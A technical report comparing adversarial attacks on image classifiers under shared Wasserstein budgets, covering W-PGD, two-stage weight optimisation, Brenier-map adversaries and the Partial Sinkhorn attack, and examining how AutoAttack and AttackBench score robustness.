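When a transport budget covers a whole dataset, the units of mass are images instead of pixels. The distance an image travels is the size of its perturbation in an ordinary norm such as $\ell_\infty$.

### Orders of the Wasserstein ball

Give each of the $N$ images a weight of $1/N$. The attacker may split image $x_i$ among several attacked versions $z$, sending a share $w_{iz}$ of its weight to each. The plan is within a budget $\epsilon$ of order $p$ if

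$$\Big(\sum_i\sum_z w_{iz}\lVert x_i-z\rVert^p\Big)^{1/p}\le\epsilon,\qquad \sum_z w_{iz}=\frac1N .$$

Labels stay with their images, so the attacker can't create errors by relabelling. All the attacked datasets that such plans can produce form the Wasserstein ball of order $p$ around the original dataset.

At order 1, $\epsilon$ limits the average change, and at order 2 it limits the root-mean-square change. As the order $p$ grows, the largest changes dominate the sum, and at order infinity $\epsilon$ limits the largest single change. Every image then has the same limit, as in the usual fixed-budget problem. An attack that keeps every image within $\epsilon$ also satisfies the limit at every finite order, so lowering the order never removes any of the attacker's options and may add some.

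Suppose four images lie at distances 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 from their nearest misclassified versions, and the budget is 0.5. The middle columns show how much of each image's mass the best attacker moves:

| Order | Distance 0.5 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 4 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity | all | none | none | none | 25% |
| 2 | all | three quarters | none | none | 43.75% |
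| 1 | all | all | a quarter | none | 56.25% |

At order 1, the attacker can move images a total distance of 2, an average of 0.5 per image. Moving the first two images uses 1.5, and the remaining 0.5 moves a quarter of the third image's mass the full distance of 2. At order 2, the squared distances can sum to at most 1. Moving the first image uses 0.25, which leaves enough to move three quarters of the second image's mass.

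Moving a quarter of an image's mass is equivalent to attacking that image a quarter of the time. The best plan needs to split the mass of at most one image, so in a test set of 10,000 images, splitting changes accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

Le and colleagues credit Ho-Nguyen and Wright with reducing this to a fractional knapsack problem. The attacker solves it by taking the images closest to an error first, then the fraction of the next image that fits the remaining budget. The only inputs are the distances from each image to its nearest error, which a smallest-change attack estimates. If the estimates are too high, the network looks more robust than it is.

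### PGD with a shared budget

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, extended PGD to these budgets. They started from a linear approximation of the loss, for which the best way to divide a small budget has a closed form. If $g_i$ is the loss gradient for image $i$, their attack, W-PGD, takes the step

$$x_i\leftarrow x_i+\alpha\,h(g_i)\Big(\frac{\lVert g_i\rVert_*}{\Upsilon}\Big)^{q-1},\qquad \Upsilon=\Big(\frac1N\sum_i\lVert g_i\rVert_*^q\Big)^{1/q},$$

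where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the dual norm, $1/p+1/q=1$, and $h(g_i)$ is the steepest direction of length 1. For $\ell_\infty$ that direction is the sign of the gradient.

At order infinity, $q=1$ and the last factor disappears, which leaves ordinary PGD. At order 2, each image's step is proportional to the size of its gradient. If two images have gradients of size 3 and 1, then $\Upsilon=\sqrt5$ and the steps have lengths $1.34\alpha$ and $0.45\alpha$. To first order, these steps raise the average loss by $2.24\alpha$, while two equal steps with the same root-mean-square length would raise it by $2\alpha$.

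After each step, the attack brings the dataset back within the budget by shrinking all the perturbations by the same factor. An exact projection would require finding the optimal matching between original and attacked images. That takes too much computation, so Bai and colleagues matched each attacked image with its original. This can only overestimate the Wasserstein distance, so the attack stays within the budget but may not use all of it.

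Gradient size is a poor guide to which images should get the budget. With cross-entropy, the gradient is often largest for images that the network already misclassifies, and changing those further adds no errors. Bai and colleagues therefore used a rectified DLR loss, which keeps its usual value for correctly classified images and is zero for all others, so an image stops moving along the gradient once the network misclassifies it.

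In 2023 they tested the attack on CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The table gives average accuracies in per cent:

| Norm and budget | AutoAttack, order infinity | W-PGD, order 2, cross-entropy | W-PGD, order 2, DLR | W-PGD, order 2, rectified DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 57.66 | 61.32 | 79.00 | 45.46 |
| $\ell_2$, 1/2 | 75.78 | 74.62 | 78.69 | 61.69 |

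A perfect attack at order 2 would do at least as well as AutoAttack, because it could reuse AutoAttack's examples. In the $\ell_\infty$ row, W-PGD therefore missed errors on at least 3.7% of the images with cross-entropy and at least 21.3% with DLR. The rectified loss reveals some of the extra power that a shared budget gives the attacker, but the table can't show how much it misses.

The linear approximation can also be used to estimate robustness without running an attack. For a small budget, the worst average loss is about the current average plus $\epsilon\Upsilon$, and Bai and colleagues converted this into approximate bounds on robust accuracy. For ResNet-18 networks at order infinity, computing the bounds took 0.49 seconds per 100 images, compared with 175 seconds for AutoAttack. At a budget of 8/255, however, the estimated lower bound for some networks was higher than their accuracy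 under AutoAttack, which is impossible for a true lower bound. The loss was therefore no longer close to linear at that distance.

### Finding candidates, then choosing weights

W-PGD produces one attacked version of each image and assigns the image's whole weight to it. Some of these versions are still correctly classified, so their share of the budget is wasted, and others are farther from the original image than necessary. The Wasserstein distributional attacks of Le and colleagues find attacked versions and divide the budget in separate steps.

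The first stage collects a few candidates for each image, always including the original. The second stage chooses the weights by solving

$$\max_{w\ge0}\ \sum_i\sum_z w_{iz}\,e_i(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_z w_{iz}=\frac1N,\quad \sum_i\sum_z w_{iz}\lVert x_i-z\rVert^p\le\epsilon^p,$$

where $e_i(z)$ is the error count for candidate $z$. Its flatness doesn't matter here, because the candidates are fixed and the objective is linear in the weights, so a linear program can maximise it directly. (Partial Sinkhorn, a 2026 attack, instead adds an entropy term to an order-1 problem of this kind.)

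The program is a restriction because it searches only part of the Wasserstein ball. When the objective is the error count, only the nearest misclassified candidate for each image matters, so sorting those candidates by distance and applying the knapsack rule would give the same answer.

Le and colleagues also designed a search for nearby errors. On CIFAR-10 it runs once for each of the three highest-scoring wrong classes:

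1. Take steps of $\epsilon/4$ that raise the logit of the chosen class relative to the true one, up to 16 times.
2. Stop at the first misclassified image.
3. Halve the interval between the last correct image and the first wrong one eight times, keeping the wrong end.

The attack keeps the closest result from the three runs. It is a smallest-change attack with a maximum distance of $4\epsilon$, and it can be run without knowing how the budget will be divided.

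The main example is a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 84.59% accuracy on clean images, under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 at order 2. W-PGD alone reduced accuracy to 46.71%. Using W-PGD to supply candidates and then optimising the weights reduced it to 31.42%, and the new search reduced it to 25.19%.

The drop to 31.42% is only partly due to the weights, because the candidates also included W-PGD's results at four times the budget and points found by bisection. In a separate comparison of four attacks across three datasets, adding the bisection points lowered average accuracy by 3 to 20 percentage points at orders 1 and 2, so much of the benefit seems to come from better estimates of distance.

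Here are the accuracies, in per cent, of the same network with optimised weights and different sources of candidates. Like the new search, the minimum-margin attack (2022) uses the gap between the true class and the other classes.

| Source of candidates | Time | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New search | 4 min | 12.89 | 25.19 | 58.54 |
| W-PGD | 5 min | 18.39 | 31.42 | 62.28 |
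| Minimum-margin attack | 2 min | 17.31 | 32.74 | 56.01 |
| AutoAttack | 104 min | 18.93 | 34.96 | 55.54 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 5 min | 19.97 | 36.42 | 58.39 |

AutoAttack is the strongest source at order infinity but only the fourth strongest at order 2. It uses most of its computation to search for any error within a fixed radius. That is enough at order infinity, where the attacker only needs to know whether an error exists within $\epsilon$, but at finite orders the attacker needs the exact distance to the error.

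At order infinity, the new search is 3 points weaker than AutoAttack but 26 times faster. That speed is a weak reason to use it there, since the minimum-margin attack is both faster and stronger. At order 2, accuracy under the new search was the lowest, or tied for the lowest, on all 18 networks that Le and colleagues tested. It averaged 29.5% on the ten CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 33.6% under W-PGD.

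The new search may have an unfair advantage because the published algorithm has no step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. If the code doesn't clip them either, some of the nearest errors the search finds may not be valid images.

The large difference between order infinity and order 2 comes mainly from order 2's looser budget. At order 2, the new search causes new errors on 59.4% of the images. If it uses the whole budget on them, their root-mean-square change is about 10.4/255, only a little above the uniform limit of 8/255. The attacker can exceed that limit because it leaves images unchanged if they are already misclassified or too hard to attack.

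### Surrogate losses can reverse a ranking

The second stage can maximise any loss over the same candidates, including cross-entropy. Le and colleagues proved two theorems on why the choice of loss matters when an evaluator compares networks by their worst-case loss. Both theorems hold at every order from 1 to infinity. They assume that the evaluator knows the exact worst case, so a better optimiser wouldn't avoid the problem.

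Their first theorem identifies the losses that rank every pair of classifiers in the same order as robust error does, for every dataset and every positive budget. A loss does this if and only if it equals the error count times a positive constant, plus a constant that may depend on the true label. Cross-entropy, the logit margin and DLR fail this condition because they assign different values to narrowly correct and confidently correct answers.

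The second theorem shows that the reversal can be nearly total. For any positive budget, there is a dataset on which a classifier with robust error arbitrarily close to 100% scores better under the surrogate than a classifier with zero robust error. The theorem covers the three losses just named, among others.

A two-class example shows how this can happen with cross-entropy. Classifier A gives the true class a probability of 0.501 on every image. Classifier B gives it 0.499 on 99% of the images and almost 1 on the rest. Suppose no perturbation available to the attacker changes either classifier's scores.

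| Classifier | Robust error | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0.691 |
| B | 99% | 0.688 |

B has the lower loss because its wrong answers are barely wrong and its few correct ones cost almost nothing.

Such extreme cases are artificial, but milder reversals occur with real networks. Le and colleagues compared the ResNet-18 with eight other networks on the CIFAR-10 test set. One of the eight had both higher robust accuracy and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 at every order shown. They recommend using surrogate losses to find candidates and the error count to choose the weights.

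### A price on distance instead of a budget

*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* replaces the order-2 budget with a penalty. For a dataset $P$, the attacker solves

$$\max_Q\ \mathbb E_Q[L]-\lambda W_2^2(Q,P)=\frac1N\sum_i\max_z\big\{L(z)-\lambda\lVert z-x_i\rVert_2^2\big\},$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of squared distance. With the price fixed, the images no longer compete for a budget, and a perfect solver could treat each one separately. In the four-image example, if an error is worth 1, the attacker would attack every image whose squared distance to an error is below $1/\lambda$.

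The solver rarely finds the exact optimum, though. A very large transport penalty makes each image's problem concave, so gradient ascent solves it, but the perturbations are then tiny. With a smaller penalty, gradient ascent can stop at a poor local maximum. The paper therefore searches over maps $T$ that send each image $x_i$ to an attacked image $T(x_i)$. This reformulation is equivalent, and it lets the solver use what the best attacked versions of different images have in common.

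### Wasted distance

An example from the paper has two data points, $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, a price of 3 and a loss with two peaks. Independent gradient ascent sends the first point to $(2.17,1.98)$, where the loss is about 159, and the second to $(-3.96,-2.00)$, where it is about 469. The attacker could do better by exchanging the destinations:

| Destinations | Average loss | Average squared distance | Value to the attacker |
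|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ascent | 314 | 18.3 | 259 |
| Exchanged | 314 | 14.0 | 272 |
| Both at the higher peak | 469 | 21.7 | 403 |

Exchanging the destinations reduces the distance travelled without changing the average loss, so the original assignment moved the points farther than necessary. A map is *cyclically monotone* if no rearrangement of its destinations among the starting points can reduce the total squared distance. The best map must have this property, since otherwise the attacker could produce the same set of attacked points with a smaller total squared distance. For labelled images, the argument applies only to exchanges within a class, because the loss at a destination also depends on the label. Independent ascent with small enough steps is always cyclically monotone in one dimension, but this example shows that it can fail to be so in two.

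The Monge gap is the avoidable part of the average squared distance, which is 4.3 in the example. The paper proves that an attacker's result falls short of the optimum by at least $\lambda$ times this gap. But the gap can be a small part of the shortfall. In the example, removing it gains 13, while sending both points to the higher peak gains 145.

### Reassigning destinations and learning a map

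Multi-start particle ascent uses both kinds of improvement. It runs gradient ascent on a batch of images, then moves each image to the destination in the batch that has the highest value for it. It repeats both steps, and several images may end up at the same destination. The final reassignment guarantees that the result is cyclically monotone on the batch.

An idealised version that runs each ascent to convergence stops after finitely many rounds. As the batch grows, its result approaches the global optimum with probability tending to 1, for any penalty on transport. This guarantee is less useful for images with thousands of pixel values, because the batch may have to be enormous before any image starts near the right peak. The number of comparisons in each reassignment grows with the square of the batch size.

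The second method learns one map for all images. A map is cyclically monotone exactly when it is a gradient (or, at kinks, a subgradient) of a convex function, so the attacker can set $T=\nabla\psi$ and search over convex functions $\psi$. An input-convex neural network guarantees convexity by using positive weights between its hidden layers and convex, nondecreasing activation functions, though weights applied directly to the image can have either sign. The attack adjusts the network's weights by gradient ascent, starting from a map that leaves images almost unchanged. Unlike reassignment, the learned map also applies to images outside the batch.

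The CIFAR-10 experiments used each method as the adversary when training a ResNet-18 for 50 epochs, then tested the trained classifier using AutoAttack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 per image. The results therefore don't directly measure how strong the adversaries are against a fixed network.

| Adversary during training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Monge gap | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
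| Independent ascent | 90.08% | 48.86% | 0.00080 | 1,320 s |
| PGD with a budget of 0.5 | 90.05% | 50.26% | 0.00081 | 659 s |
| Entropy-regularised sampling (WFR) | 91.03% | 50.37% | 0.00563 | 6,396 s |
| Unconstrained network map | 89.46% | 44.27% | 0.00325 | 11,051 s |
| Multi-start ascent | 91.39% | 54.47% | 0.00047 | 3,612 s |
| Convex-network map | 91.41% | 57.71% | 0.0000001 | 4,037 s |

The best evidence that the convexity constraint helps comes from comparing the two network maps, which had the same depth and width. The constrained map produced a classifier that was 13.4 points more robust.

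The evidence that wasted distance explains the results is weaker. The two most robust classifiers have the smallest gaps, but the third most robust, WFR, has the largest. The gaps are also tiny. At the penalty weight of 30 used in training, the gap for independent ascent lowers the adversary's objective by only about 0.024.

Reassignment should also be very rare on this dataset if the code follows the printed objective. Two photographs whose pixel values differ by an average of 20 brightness levels are at least 4.3 apart in $\ell_2$. If one took over the other's destination, it would incur a penalty of over 400, even if that destination lay half a unit closer. Cross-entropy could not plausibly rise by nearly that much. Multi-start ascent also took 30 gradient steps per image, while independent ascent took 20, which may explain part of its 5.6-point advantage.

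The classifiers in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* are not especially robust. Bai and colleagues list 19 CIFAR-10 networks that kept between 66% and 85% accuracy at the same $\ell_2$ budget, including a ResNet-18 at 74.4%. Some of those networks were trained on extra images, and the Brenier paper doesn't aim for the best training recipe. It improves on fairly weak baselines, so its gains may not carry over to stronger ones.

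## An entropy penalty on the coupling: the Partial Sinkhorn attack

When an attacker shares one budget across a dataset, cross-entropy tends to favour using it on images that the classifier already gets wrong. Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2026) try to correct this with an entropy penalty in *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization*. They give each image its own coupling, which records how much brightness moves from each pixel to every other, and the penalty favours couplings that spread brightness over many destinations.

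### From a distribution to one coupling per image

Bertolace and colleagues start with an attacker who picks the worst distribution within an order-1 Wasserstein distance $\epsilon$ of the dataset and may split images. They then allow only one attacked image $z_i$ for each original $x_i$:

$$\max_{z_1,\dots,z_n}\ \frac1n\sum_i L(z_i,y_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_i\lVert x_i-z_i\rVert_1\le\epsilon .$$

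Next they add a coupling $\Pi_i$ for each image, with row sums $x_i$ and column sums $z_i$, and limit the average transport cost instead of the average $\ell_1$ change. Finally, they add an entropy term of weight $\lambda$ to the objective:

$$\max_{z,\,\Pi}\ \frac1n\sum_i L(z_i,y_i)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i\sum_{j,k}\Pi_{ijk}\log\Pi_{ijk}.$$

| Step | Type of change | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
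| One attacked image per original | restriction | the best average loss can only fall |
| One coupling per image | equivalent if the attack must preserve each image's total brightness, otherwise a restriction | the best loss stays the same or falls |
| Entropy term | same allowed set, new objective | the chosen attack may have a lower loss than the best one |

The restriction in the first row follows from the definitions, because a set of attacked images within the average budget is one of the distributions the attacker may choose. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues give this argument in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019). Bertolace and colleagues prove the same bound with a longer argument that uses duality. They attribute the inequality to an exchange of a maximum and a minimum, which alone gives the opposite inequality, but the bound is correct.

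The restriction reduces the attainable value very little on a large dataset. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) show in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* that for general losses, as for the error count in the previous section, the worst distribution needs to split at most one image, so the reduction shrinks roughly as $1/n$. The reduction is zero if the loss is concave in the image. The Partial Sinkhorn algorithm assumes a convex loss, for which splitting can help.

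Bertolace and colleagues also state that the value of the entropy-penalised problem is at least that of the original one. They give no proof, and the printed values have opposite signs because one problem maximises the loss and the other minimises its negative. Reversing the sign doesn't fully fix the claim, because as $\lambda$ goes to zero, the penalised value approaches the best value without splitting, which can be lower than the original one.

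### A coupling that only counts brightness

The equivalence proof assumes that $x$ and $z$ each sum to 1 and that moving a unit of mass costs 2 between any two different pixels and 0 if it stays put. The cheapest coupling then leaves as much mass in place as possible. Pixel $i$ can keep at most $\min(x_i,z_i)$, so the cost is

$$2\Big(1-\sum_i\min(x_i,z_i)\Big)=\sum_i|x_i-z_i| .$$

The equality holds because $\min(a,b)=\tfrac12(a+b-|a-b|)$ and both images sum to 1. For example, changing $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ to $(0.5, 0.2, 0.3)$ leaves 0.9 of the mass in place and moves 0.1. The transport cost is 0.2, which equals the $\ell_1$ distance.

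A move to the neighbouring pixel therefore has the same transport cost as a move across the image, whereas in the couplings that Wu and colleagues optimised, the cost grew with distance. The Partial Sinkhorn coupling contains no spatial information, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would leave the budget unchanged.

The proof requires the original and perturbed images to have the same total brightness, but that total need not be 1. A coupling can't create or remove brightness, whereas an ordinary $\ell_1$ attack can darken one pixel without brightening another, so the coupling version is more restricted on ordinary images. For the four-pixel classifier from the start of the report, with weights $(2,-1,1,0)$, darkening the first pixel lowers the score by 2 per unit of $\ell_1$ change. If the total must stay the same, the best move shifts brightness from the first pixel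 to the second, which lowers the score by only 1.5 per unit.

### Budget spent on existing errors

For a linear classifier with two classes, let the margin $m$ be the score in favour of the true class, so that a negative margin means an error. Cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and as the margin falls, the loss rises at the rate $1/(1+e^m)$. This rate is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at a margin of −2, so the same small drop in margin raises the loss about seven times as much for the image that is already misclassified.

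Suppose two images have margins of 1 and −1, and the shared budget can lower the margins by 1.2 in total:

| Budget spent on | Margins afterwards | Average loss | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither image | 1, −1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Correctly classified image | −0.2, −1 | 1.06 | 2 |
| Misclassified image | 1, −2.2 | 1.31 | 1 |

Maximising the loss selects the last row, which adds no error. This problem would not arise if each image had a separate budget, because the two images would not draw on the same one.

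Kuhn and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, the budget has order 1 and pixel values have no limits, the attacker can approach the highest possible average loss by moving an ever smaller share of a single image's probability mass ever farther away. The average loss rises by $\epsilon$ times the steepest slope of the loss, while the error rate barely changes.

### The algorithm

Written as a minimisation, the penalised objective is the entropy term minus the average loss. The entropy term is convex, and Bertolace and colleagues assume that the loss is convex in the image too, so the objective is a difference of two convex functions. The convex–concave procedure handles such problems by replacing the second function with its tangent at the current point and solving the convex problem that remains. Each round of Partial Sinkhorn does the following:

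1. Compute the loss gradient $g_i$ at the current version of each attacked image.
2. For a trial price $\psi$ on transport, divide the brightness of each original pixel $j$ among the destinations $k$:

$$\Pi_{ijk}=x_{ij}\,\frac{e^{(g_{ik}-\psi C_{jk})/\lambda}}{\sum_l e^{(g_{il}-\psi C_{jl})/\lambda}} .$$

3. Adjust $\psi$ by Newton's method, repeating the second step, until the average transport cost meets the budget.
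4. Take the column sums of each coupling as the new attacked image.

The scaling updates come from *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, but Partial Sinkhorn fits only the row sums because the column sums are the attacked image, which the algorithm has to compute.

The second step uses the same formula as Wu and colleagues' smoothed Frank–Wolfe step, except that all images share one price and the attack moves all the way to the new couplings instead of averaging them with the old ones. This fits a general result in *CCCP is Frank-Wolfe in disguise* (Yurtsever and Sra, 2022) that the convex–concave procedure is a special case of Frank–Wolfe.

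With the flat cost from the proof, $C$ takes only two values, so an attacker can get the column sums from a few sums over the pixels, without computing or storing the couplings.

The flat cost also makes the upper limit on brightness important. Every destination has the same cost, so without the entropy term, all the brightness that moves goes to the pixel with the largest gradient. Entropy spreads it out, but a pixel can still exceed full brightness. Bertolace and colleagues restrict images to valid pixel values and mention projected steps, but their printed algorithm has no projection step. If their code follows it, some of the attacked images may be invalid.

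### Whether entropy protects the budget

The entropy term depends only on the coupling, not on whether the classifier already gets the image wrong. A misclassified image still has a larger gradient, so the formula still moves more of its brightness, although the penalty reduces this effect.

To see by how much, take two images that each have one unit of brightness and one possible move. Suppose this move raises the loss by 0.12 per unit for the correctly classified image and 0.88 for the misclassified one. If the budget lets 10% of the brightness move on average, the formula gives:

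| Entropy weight $\lambda$ | Moved in correctly classified image | Moved in misclassified image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 19.99% |
| 1 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 10 | 9.7% | 10.3% |

A strong penalty splits the budget almost evenly between the two images, which is better than giving it all to the misclassified one. But no value of $\lambda$ gives the correctly classified image the larger share. A strong penalty also weakens the gradient's influence on where brightness goes within an image, so the attack uses more of the budget on useless moves.

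A loss that stops rising once an image is misclassified addresses the problem more directly. If the attacker maximises $-\max(m,0)$, the loss has zero slope for a misclassified image, so the attack allocates no budget to it. The rectified DLR loss of Bai and colleagues works the same way and made their attack far stronger than plain DLR did. Stopping the updates for each image at its first error should have much the same effect, provided the attack can reassign the unused budget to other images.

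For a linear classifier, the capped margin is also concave in the image, so the problem with one attacked image per original becomes a linear program. A solver can find its global optimum, and by Gao and Kleywegt's result, splitting images would not improve on it.

The cap still doesn't determine which correctly classified images the attacker should choose. The slope is the same for images with margins of 0.5 and 2, so an attack that can lower the margins by 0.5 in total might lower only the second and cause no error. Cross-entropy does better because its slope is larger for the image closer to the boundary. To maximise the number of errors, the attacker should follow the knapsack rule of the previous section, which Gao and Kleywegt also derive.

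### What convergence guarantees

A convex loss never falls below its tangent, so each full step is at least as good as the linearised problem predicts, and the penalised objective never gets worse. Bertolace and colleagues prove that if a subsequence of the attacked images converges, its limit satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of the penalised problem, meaning that no small allowed change improves the objective to first order.

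That point may not be the global optimum, or even a good attack. In the example with margins of 1 and −1, putting the whole budget on the misclassified image satisfies the same conditions for the unpenalised loss but causes no new error. The theorem concerns the penalised loss and gives no guarantee about the error rate.

Yurtsever and Sra also show that after $k$ rounds of the convex–concave procedure, at least one of the points visited violates the optimality conditions by no more than $1/k$ times the gap between the initial and best objective values. Partial Sinkhorn averaged seven rounds in the MNIST experiments, so the bound there is one seventh of that gap.

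The convexity assumption holds for a linear classifier with cross-entropy but generally fails for a deep network. When it fails, the tangent can overestimate the loss, and a full step can make the attack worse. In a 2025 draft, Bertolace and colleagues note that any twice-differentiable function is a difference of convex functions. Applying this to a deep network would require adding a convex term to both parts of the objective, and the row-by-row formula would then no longer solve the problem.

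### Experiments on points and digits

The first experiment used 1,000 points in two dimensions, from two classes that a straight line can separate. Bertolace and colleagues trained a linear classifier on them with cross-entropy and attacked it with and without the entropy penalty, at a budget of 0.1. They describe the budget as a limit on each point, but it was probably a limit on the average, because some points moved to extreme positions without the penalty. With the penalty, points near the boundary moved just across it.

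The evidence for this difference is a pair of scatter plots, with no count of new errors. If the code enforces the coupling constraints, the setting is also unusually restrictive, because a coupling preserves the sum of a point's two coordinates, so each point can move only along a diagonal line.

In the second experiment, Bertolace and colleagues attacked linear MNIST classifiers that distinguish 0 from 1 and 3 from 8. They trained the classifiers with the logistic loss, attacked separate test images, and plotted accuracy against the average $\ell_1$ change per image, from 0 to 200. Images whose pixel values sum to 1 can differ by at most 2 in $\ell_1$ distance, so the team evidently measured the changes on the images' ordinary brightness scale. For comparison, a fast gradient sign step with $\epsilon=0.25$ changes a 784-pixel image by up to 196.

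On both pairs of digits, Partial Sinkhorn lowered accuracy more than the fast gradient sign method did at the same average change. Its advantage was largest for small changes, and the two attacks performed similarly for large ones. The paper gives these results only as curves, without accuracy figures or the value of $\lambda$. It doesn't include an MNIST attack without the entropy term, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty helped.

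Partial Sinkhorn took an average of 7 outer iterations and 56 inner iterations, or scaling steps. The reported running time is 394 milliseconds "per inner loop" for a batch of 64 images on one processor core without a graphics card. If an inner loop means all the scaling steps in one outer iteration, a batch took about 3 seconds. If it means a single scaling step, and each outer iteration had 56 of them, a batch took about two and a half minutes. There is no reported running time for the fast gradient sign method, which needs one gradient per image, compared with about seven for Partial Sinkhorn.

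### Which baselines are missing

The fast gradient sign method is the only baseline in the experiments. Ordinary $\ell_\infty$ PGD would have added little, because the gradient of a two-class linear classifier has the same signs everywhere, so PGD would end at the same image as one full sign step. A comparison with the dataset-wide attack of Bai and colleagues, or with $\ell_1$-APGD, would have been more informative.

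The choice of distance also favours Partial Sinkhorn. The sign step is the best attack on a linear classifier under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, but the experiment measures $\ell_1$ change. On the four-pixel classifier, the sign step lowers the score by 1.33 per unit of $\ell_1$ change, while the best move that preserves total brightness lowers it by 1.5. The sign step also changes every image by the same amount, even images that are already misclassified, while Partial Sinkhorn can divide its budget unevenly among images. Bertolace and colleagues chose average $\ell_1$ change as a common measure for the two attacks, but matching the attacks on it removes neither advantage. Some or all of Partial Sinkhorn's gain at small changes could therefore come from the changes it is allowed to make rather than from a better search.

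For these classifiers, an evaluator could compute the strongest possible attack almost exactly. To find the smallest $\ell_1$ change that causes an error, the evaluator would move pixels to their limits in order of weight, largest first, until the label changes. Applying the knapsack rule to the sizes of these changes gives the highest error rate for any average $\ell_1$ budget. Comparing Partial Sinkhorn with this result would show how far it falls short of the best $\ell_1$ attack. Repeating the calculation with total brightness fixed would show how much of that shortfall comes from imperfect optimisation and how much from the coupling constraint.

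## Comparing formulations at equal cost

To isolate the effect of the search, an evaluator has to give both attacks the same allowed set, network and images, and cap the queries each may use. The MNIST test of Partial Sinkhorn did not isolate this effect.

Restarts and tuning have to count toward the same query limit. Trying five step sizes on a network and keeping the best takes as many queries as five restarts, but the trials are easy to leave out of the total. The attacks should also use the same rule for choosing which image to return, since some implementations return the last image of a run even when an earlier one was better. Two attacks with the same nominal perturbation budget may use different amounts of it, so Shirian and colleagues reran their uncapped attacks with exactly as much total change as the capped ones had used.

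### AutoAttack's fixed sequence

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, settles most of these choices in advance. It runs four attacks in order, and each one gets only the images that the earlier ones failed to fool. An image that survives to the end takes about 9,700 queries:

| Attack | Runs per image | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 steps | 200 |
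| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 9 runs of 100 steps | 1,800 |
| FAB, targeted | 9 runs of 100 steps | 2,700 |
| Square Attack | 1 run | 5,000 |

The average number of queries per image therefore depends on the network. The maximum that Scionis and colleagues recorded in July 2026 was 7,566 queries, for a CIFAR-10 network that kept 77.1% accuracy. Networks that AutoAttack broke completely took fewer than 200.

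Auto-PGD and Square Attack search within a fixed budget, with and without gradients, while FAB looks for the smallest change. (Croce and Hein use the targeted version of FAB because the untargeted one needs the gradients of all the logits at every step, which takes too much memory on ImageNet.) Mixing formulations helps because an attack can fail badly on one network, and because attacks with similar success rates may fool different images. Both effects show up in the robust accuracies that Croce and Hein measured in 2020, in per cent:

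| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB, targeted | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 A | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 B | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

On network B, FAB found no adversarial examples, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, the same as without an attack. On network C, the four attacks together lowered accuracy almost two points further than the best single attack. Across 49 networks, the robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack was lower than the originally published figure in all but one case, and more than ten points lower in 13.

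### How much of the sequence is necessary

Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More?*, switched AutoAttack's components on and off for four CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the share of 1,000 images misclassified, the average queries per image and the total running time for two of them, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255:

| Attacks run | Robust network | Network with obscured gradients |
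|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 28.6%; 196 queries; 73 s | 65.6%; 142 queries; 21 s |
| + Auto-PGD, targeted | 32.2%; 1,440; 556 s | 76.7%; 610; 197 s |
| + FAB | 32.2%; 3,290; 1,257 s | 76.7%; 1,210; 362 s |
| + Square | 32.2%; 6,683; 2,452 s | 86.3%; 1,766; 693 s |

On the robust network, the last two attacks took 78% of the queries and fooled no additional images. Results on the other two robust networks were nearly the same. On the network with obscured gradients, Square Attack fooled almost another tenth of the images. An evaluator who drops Square Attack saves about half the queries on most networks but can miss vulnerable images on those with obscured gradients.

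Some researchers shorten the sequence anyway. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB and cuts the steps from 100 to 40, which gives robust accuracies about 0.5 points higher than those in the RobustBench ranking. The study attacks every network this way, so comparisons among them are fair, but its figures shouldn't be compared with the ranking's.

AutoAttack's fixed settings also don't show how much further a stronger attack would lower robust accuracy. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) ran Square Attack on network B with 30 restarts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. They then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the result of the gradient attacks. The warning can't appear if all four attacks miss the same images.

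### Scoring an attack by the area it leaves

AttackBench (Cinà et al., 2024) compares attacks rather than defences. For each image, it records the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation found by any attack in the benchmark. These sizes give a curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget that no single attack's curve can fall below.

Let $A$ be the area under an attack's curve and $A^*$ the area under the best-of-all curve. If $\rho_0$ is the accuracy without an attack and $\epsilon_0$ is the budget at which the best-of-all curve reaches zero, the attack's optimality score on one network is

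$$\frac{\rho_0\,\epsilon_0-A}{\rho_0\,\epsilon_0-A^*},$$

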